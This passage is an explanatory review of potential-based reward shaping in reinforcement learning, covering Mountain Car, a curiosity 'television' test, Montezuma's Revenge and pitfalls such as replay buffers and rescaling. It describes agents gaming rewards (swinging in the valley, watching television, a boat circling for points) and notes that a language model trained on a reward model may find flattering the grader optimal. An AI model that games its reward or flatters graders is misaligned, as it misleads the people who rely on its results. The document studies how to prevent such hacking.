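The agent must also find and follow a policy that maximises the shaped return. Suppose its potential has levelled off only because it never enters a certain room. Going there might raise the potential a lot, so the policy with the highest shaped return might visit the room at the expense of the task. This incentive remains, even though the potential is level, until the agent follows that policy and collects the increase.

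Neural-network agents may never find such a policy, and Bahrpeyma doesn't confirm the theorem for deep-learning implementations.

### Mountain Car

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on *Mountain Car*, a standard problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to swing back and forth in a valley to build up speed. The task reward is −1 per step, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. Every episode that misses the goal scores −200, so the agent has nothing to learn from until it succeeds.

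The pseudo-rewards all used the car's *displacement*, its horizontal distance from the bottom of the valley. The agents learnt with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, in ten training runs for each condition:

| Pseudo-reward | Scaling factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Baseline |
| Displacement, paid at every step | 4 | Pseudo-reward hacking |
| Displacement as an ordinary potential | 10 | No hacking, but no improvement |
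| Smoothed maximum displacement as a BAMPF | 10 | Faster learning without hacking |

With a scaling factor of 4, the direct bonus exceeds the penalty for a step whenever the displacement is above 0.25. A car can therefore get more reward by continuing to swing widely in the valley than by finishing. A small enough factor would keep the bonus below the penalty, and Lidayan and colleagues note that the bonus's safety depends on its scale.

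The ordinary potential can't cause this problem, but the car has to go back through the bottom to build up speed. Moving out to a displacement of 0.3 adds about 3 to the reward and returning subtracts about 3, so the agent gets no lasting credit for a wider swing. Bahrpeyma points out that results about preserving the optimal policy show that shaping is safe but don't show that it helps.

The BAMPF gives lasting credit because its potential depends on the furthest the car has ever been. A wider swing than before shows that the agent has learnt something about building up speed. At each step, the smoothed maximum M changes to

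M_new = 0.5 × max(M_old, displacement) + 0.5 × M_old.

If M is 0.2 and the car reaches 0.4, M rises to 0.3. With a scaling factor of 10 and γ = 0.99, the pseudo-reward is 10 × (0.99 × 0.3 − 0.2), or 0.97, which almost cancels the penalty for the step. If the car then rolls back, M doesn't fall, and each step has a pseudo-reward of only −0.03. M carries over from one episode to the next, so the agent can't be rewarded twice for the same increase.

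Lidayan and colleagues state that this version preserves optimality at any scale, but a larger factor makes the temporary distortion larger. Displacement in Mountain Car reaches at most about 1, so a factor of 10 gives a potential of up to about 10. Since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, a policy that maximises the shaped return loses at most about 1.3 in discounted task return, even at the start of training. A policy that never reaches the goal loses about 87. With a factor of 1,000, the limit would be about 130, which is too large to rule out hacking early on. The distortion would still fade once M levelled off.

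### Converting curiosity

Displacement is easy to turn into a suitable potential because the designer can use the maximum reached so far. Curiosity, the prediction-error reward that Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, is harder to convert because prediction errors rise and fall.

Lidayan and colleagues built a small version of the television problem with eight states in a row, S0 to S7. The agent starts at S0 and gets a task reward only at S7. It can move left, move right or watch television. Watching has an effect only in S1 and S2, where it sends the agent to one of those two states at random. Each episode lasts eight steps. The agent learns by Q-learning with γ = 0.95 and takes some actions at random.

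The agent's model predicts the state that has most often followed each action. One observation is enough to make it correct for ordinary moves, but it is wrong about the television half the time, however much the agent watches. The curiosity reward is η/2 times the distance between the predicted and actual states, where η is a weight the designer chooses. With η = 4, each step of watching gives an average reward of 1. An agent that spends one step going to S1 and seven watching gets about 5.7 per episode after discounting.

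When η was 4 or more, the agents reliably learnt to watch television instead of collecting the task reward. At S3, they came to value going back towards the television more than going on.

A year after the curiosity method appeared, Yuri Burda and colleagues reduced this problem with *random network distillation*, which rewards errors in predicting features of the current state. A television that flips between a few pictures soon becomes familiar and stops producing rewards. But one with endless new pictures can still keep the agent watching, and the agent may overlook new ways of moving between states that look familiar. Lidayan and colleagues therefore split curiosity into two parts, one for unfamiliar states and one for learning what actions do.

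For unfamiliar states, they use an ordinary potential φ(s), equal to the error that a fixed model makes in predicting features of s. By the 1999 theorem of Ng and colleagues, such a potential can't make it worthwhile to stay at the television. (In an episode of finite length, this part still needs a final potential of zero.)

For learning what actions do, they build a potential that depends on the history:

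1. Choose a fixed set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. After each step, measure how far the prediction model's average error on this set has fallen since training began. Lidayan and colleagues call this reduction the model's *accuracy*.
3. Use the smoothed maximum of this accuracy as the potential, with the same formula as in Mountain Car.

If the potential is 2 and the accuracy reaches 3, the potential rises to 2.5. If the accuracy then drops to 1, the potential stays at 2.5. The potential can't rise forever either, because the error on a fixed set can't go below zero. Even if the set includes transitions at the television, watching it may improve the predictions a little at first but can't keep improving them forever.

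The pseudo-reward is the sum of the two parts. The model that measures unfamiliar states must not change in response to the agent's actions within an episode, or φ(s) would no longer depend only on the state. The set of transitions must stay the same over enough episodes for the accuracy potential to level off.

A designer can still update both every few batches of training, so that the agent doesn't run out of things to explore. For instance, the new set might contain the transitions that the prediction model currently gets most wrong. But the potential can rise again with each new set, so the wait for it to level off starts over.

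In the eight-state test, the converted curiosity helped agents find the task reward sooner and didn't lead them to settle at the television. Each part also helped when used alone. At S3, the agents learnt to value going right more than going left long before they received any task reward. Agents without pseudo-rewards saw no difference between the two until they were reaching S7 reliably. Lidayan and colleagues averaged these results over 20 training runs.

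The conversion was easier in this test than it would usually be. Lidayan and colleagues set the fixed model's errors by hand, at 0 for S0, 1 for S1 to S3 and 3 for S4 to S7. Moving from S3 to S4 adds 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85 to the reward, while moving back and forth between S1 and S2 subtracts 0.05 per step. The states that count as most unfamiliar are also nearest the task reward, so this potential partly guides the agent toward that reward. The researchers also hand-picked the transitions used to measure accuracy, and multiplied that part of the potential by 5 to match the size of the task reward.

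Lidayan and colleagues describe converting pseudo-rewards as a manual process. This is manageable in problems with 100 levers, a car in a valley or eight states in a row, where a designer can see what there is to learn. In a large video game, the designer would have to choose transitions that represent what is worth learning before knowing which parts of the game matter. The designer would then have to judge how long to keep those transitions fixed.

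## What does the guarantee leave uncovered?

### A task reward that misses the goal

Both theorems protect the task reward, whether or not it matches the intended goal. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to crash itself to collect more points, although the aim was to finish first. Lidayan and colleagues use this as an example of a misleading signal. A boat can score well and still lose the race, whereas in Pong the player with more points wins.

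Suppose the designers had made winning the task reward and used the points collected so far as a potential. With γ = 0.99, a boat that circles and collects 10 points per step gets a pseudo-reward of 9.9 for the first step, which then falls by 0.1 per step, reaches zero at the hundredth step and is negative after that. Over an endless run the discounted total is zero, so a boat that planned far enough ahead would gain nothing by circling.

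If the designers had made points the only task reward, circling would be the best policy, and the theorem guarantees that it would remain the best with a BAMPF added. A well-chosen BAMPF might even help the agent discover circling sooner.

For the same reason, a designer can't use a BAMPF to repair a faulty task reward. Suppose a designer adds a penalty when a robot overextends its joints. If damage already lowers the task reward, the penalty only gives the robot earlier feedback, which a BAMPF can also do. But if the task reward ignores damage, only the penalty discourages it. In that case the penalty belongs in the task reward, because converting it to a BAMPF would make its effects cancel out over time, and a policy that wrecks the joints could be optimal.

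Still, BAMPFs can make it easier to choose a good task reward. A designer may reward a proxy such as points because the agent reaches the intended goal too rarely to learn from it. With a BAMPF, the designer can reward only the goal and use the proxy as a potential.

This option isn't available when nobody can write down the goal as a reward. Developers often train language models on scores from a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's comparisons between answers. Bahrpeyma points out that these scores replace the task reward instead of adding to it, so there is no separate task reward for shaping to leave unchanged. The language model may then find answers that score well but people wouldn't want. If flattering the grader earned the highest score, treating the score as the task reward and adding a BAMPF to it would still leave flattery optimal.

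### Learners that don't look far enough ahead

Lidayan and colleagues warn that more powerful algorithms may be better at hacking pseudo-rewards. Their guarantees are strongest for learners that are close to optimal, and a BAMPF can still mislead a weaker learner.

Take the boat again, with winning as the task reward and points as the potential. Suppose the finish is too far away for the boat to take it into account, and racing towards it earns no points. The boat plans k steps ahead and makes a new plan after every step. If it circles, it will have 10k more points at the end of its plan than if it races. This makes circling look better by γᵏ × 10k:

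| Steps planned ahead | Apparent advantage of circling |
|---|---|
| 20 | 164 |
| 100 | 366 |
| 500 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 |

Circling's advantage over racing doesn't shrink as the boat collects points, because both start from the same potential. A boat that plans 20 steps ahead therefore keeps circling even after all its pseudo-rewards have become negative. Planning 100 steps ahead strengthens the incentive to circle, while planning 1,000 steps ahead almost removes it. So a more capable learner can be more prone to hacking, until it plans far enough ahead for the guarantee to help.

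A limit on the potential also helps. If the points carry over between races and stop counting at 200, a boat that already has 200 gains nothing more by circling. Lidayan and colleagues add that some algorithms can't distinguish returns that differ by less than an amount d. Shaping stops affecting such an algorithm once it plans far enough ahead. For a potential between −10 and 10, with γ = 0.99 and d = 0.1, it must plan about 530 steps ahead.

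Bahrpeyma describes Eric Wiewiora's 2003 proof of a more reassuring result for one simple kind of learner, Q-learning with a table of values. Adding a fixed potential-based reward has the same effect on the agent's behaviour as using the potential as the table's starting values. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience gradually corrects. The result holds only if the agent chooses actions by comparing their values, and it doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

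Wiewiora's result also helps explain how shaping can speed up learning without changing the best policy. A learner with poor initial estimates can benefit from better ones, but a Bayes-optimal learner already plans correctly from its prior, so a BAMPF doesn't improve its choices. The exact guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the learners that benefit from shaping.

### Safe shaping that doesn't help

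A pseudo-reward of zero is safe but useless, and the ordinary potential in Mountain Car was hardly more useful. Researchers have tried several ways to keep the benefits of an exploration bonus without changing the optimal policy.

In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko allowed the potential to change during training. If φₜ is the potential at step t, their pseudo-reward for moving from s to s′ is γφₜ₊₁(s′) − φₜ(s). The potentials cancel as before, because each step subtracts what the previous step added. Lidayan and colleagues object that the proof does not cover episodic tasks. Bahrpeyma restates the result for these tasks and adds the condition that the final potential must not depend on the agent's last action. Setting the final potential to zero satisfies this condition.

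*Potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), a 2024 method from Forbes's research group, gives exploration bonuses as usual and subtracts them all at the last step of the episode. Lidayan and colleagues consider this inappropriate for bonuses that represent the value of information, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

PBIM also has a practical problem with long episodes. Because of discounting, a later penalty must be larger than the bonus it cancels. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 at the start of a 640-step episode takes a penalty of about 600, and PBIM had worked in episodes of up to this length. In a 4,500-step episode, the penalty is more than 10¹⁹.

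*Generalized reward matching* (GRM) lets the designer choose when to take back each bonus. With a delay of one step, the agent receives the current bonus minus 1/γ times the previous bonus. This is equivalent to using the latest bonus, divided by γ, as the potential and setting the final potential to zero, which is Grześ's correction for episodes. GRM with this delay is therefore close to the direct conversion from pseudo-reward to BAMPF that Lidayan and colleagues suggest, with this correction added. A third method, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), gradually shrinks the bonus to zero, so the agent finishes training on the task reward alone.

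Forbes tested all three in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where agents rarely get any task reward without an exploration bonus. The agents learned with PPO, and their bonus came from random network distillation (RND), which rewards unfamiliar observations. RND can lead to hacking in this game. Agents tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

Forbes also introduced *action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS) and a variant called ADOPES. The table compares each method with the unmodified RND bonus. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

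| Method | Training runs | Task reward compared with RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | 1 for each of two versions | None at all |
| GRM, one-step delay | 10 for each of two versions | Lower (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Good early on, then lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher on average |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

The PBIM agents quickly learned to stand still, which Forbes attributes to the observed end-of-episode penalties of around 10¹⁹. PIES did well until its bonus neared zero, halfway through training. Its performance then fell rapidly and never recovered. Its smaller bonus may explain why it did well early on, since a version of ADOPES with half of RND's bonus also learned faster.

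ADOPS uses the agent's estimates of how much task reward and pseudo-reward to expect. Suppose the agent expects 10 in task reward and 2 in pseudo-reward if it continues as it is, for a total of 12. Watching a television would reduce its task reward to 8 but bring 7 in pseudo-reward, for a total of 15. ADOPS subtracts just over 3 from the pseudo-reward, so the television looks slightly worse than continuing. If another action would raise the task reward to 11 but bring no pseudo-reward, ADOPS adds 1 to bring the total to 12. If the pseudo-reward wouldn't mislead the agent, ADOPS doesn't change it.

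ADOPS may suppress exploration less than the other methods because, until the agent finds some task reward, no action should look worse for the task than any other, so no bonus should need reducing. But its estimates are unreliable early in training, so ADOPES starts with the unmodified bonus and phases in the correction.

ADOPS doesn't use the potential form. This is compatible with the necessity proof because the proof concerns safety in every environment, while ADOPS adjusts the bonus to the values in one environment. In the earlier example, one action earns 0.5 in task reward and the other leads only to a bonus of 1. If the agent currently takes the first action, ADOPS would cut the bonus to just under 0.5. In an environment where entering the bonus state was the better choice for the task, ADOPS would leave the whole bonus in place.

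The agent has to learn these values, so ADOPS can mislead it while it learns. Forbes's proof covers only the agent's final policy. It also assumes that the learner won't settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would make it clearly better. Theorem 4.2 is more demanding because it covers all the reward the agent receives from its first step onward.

The experiment is good evidence against PBIM and one-step GRM in long games with rare rewards. The evidence that ADOPES improves on RND is weaker because it comes from one game and Forbes compared several methods. Neither Forbes nor Lidayan and colleagues tested a potential that only rises, such as the number of rooms visited so far, in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

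Such a potential would avoid PBIM's enormous penalties, but it might not help much. A far-sighted agent's reason to explore comes from the potential left over at the end of an episode, which can also draw it away from the task. After 4,500 steps with γ = 0.99, discounting multiplies this leftover by about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which removes nearly all of that risk and of the reason to explore. Any benefit would have to come from the agent's failure to foresee later negative pseudo-rewards.

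### Replay, learned values and rescaled rewards

The theorems describe what is optimal under the shaped return, but training software often stores, estimates or rescales rewards in ways the proofs don't cover. Bahrpeyma discusses several places where this can cause problems.

Many algorithms keep a *replay buffer* of past steps and train on them repeatedly. This is awkward if the potential has changed since the agent took those steps. For example, with the count of visited states as the potential and γ = 0.99, the agent received 0.89 for entering its eleventh state. By the time the software replays this step, the agent has visited 50 states. The software could handle the old step in several ways:

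- It could keep the original 0.89. This is the reward the agent actually received, but the buffer then mixes rewards from different stages of training.
- It could use the current count for both potentials, which gives 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5. The calculation is consistent, but the reward for finding a new state has disappeared.
- It could update only the potential after the step, which gives 0.99 × 50 − 10 = 39.5. This is simply wrong, because the potentials no longer cancel.

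Bahrpeyma suggests keeping the potential fixed for a period and emptying the buffer before changing it. This makes training more consistent but wastes old data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing these choices.

The bandit and Mountain Car experiments of Lidayan and colleagues avoided the problem because A2C and PPO learn from recent experience. In the test with 100 levers, however, a deep Q-network trained on replayed steps from the agent's whole past and still learned to pull the right lever. So a BAMPF can work with replay, at least in a problem with one state and a potential that soon levels off.

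Learned value estimates can also cause problems. Many algorithms train a *critic*, a network that predicts future rewards, and use its predictions to improve the policy. With the Mountain Car BAMPF, the same movement can earn a positive pseudo-reward early in training and a slightly negative one later. A critic whose only inputs are the car's position and velocity can't distinguish these cases, so its predictions become outdated as the potential changes and have to be updated.

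The problem is worse if the designer uses the critic's own predictions as the potential, because the critic then affects the rewards it is learning to predict. Researchers have analysed this feedback for agents that store values in a table, but Bahrpeyma notes that these results don't cover agents that use neural networks and reuse old data.

Training software may also rescale rewards to keep them within a convenient range. Bahrpeyma warns that this can change the size of the pseudo-reward relative to the task reward. It can also interfere with the cancellation of potentials. For example, ignoring discounting, if the potential rises by 3 and later falls by 3, but the software starts halving rewards in between, the agent gains 3 and loses only 1.5. The effect is small if the scale changes slowly, and a designer can catch larger changes by monitoring the task reward and pseudo-reward separately.

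In theory, potentials that differ only by a constant are equivalent, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant can measurably affect how well deep reinforcement learning works. In the test with 100 levers, every pull eventually gave a pseudo-reward of −10. Subtracting 100 from the potential would have changed this to zero without changing which lever was best.

In 2026 Müller and Kudenko used a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to compare examples of the agent's behaviour. A second network learns the potential from the model's preferences. If the potential stays fixed and meets the usual conditions, a mistaken preference can slow learning but can't change the optimal policy. However, their system retrains the potential periodically and recalculates the rewards in the replay buffer.

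Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 theorem on changing potentials to argue that their method is still safe. Bahrpeyma doesn't accept this without a further argument. If the system updates only one of the two potentials in an old step, they no longer cancel. If it updates both, the agent faces a series of problems, each with the right optimal policy, but the 2012 theorem doesn't show that the agent will learn that policy while the rewards keep changing.

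Bahrpeyma recommends testing the whole training system as well as checking the formula. Designers can supply a bad pseudo-reward to see whether the agent recovers, or freeze the potential to see whether changes to it are causing problems. They should also track the task reward separately throughout training, because a rising shaped return may only mean that the agent has found more pseudo-reward.
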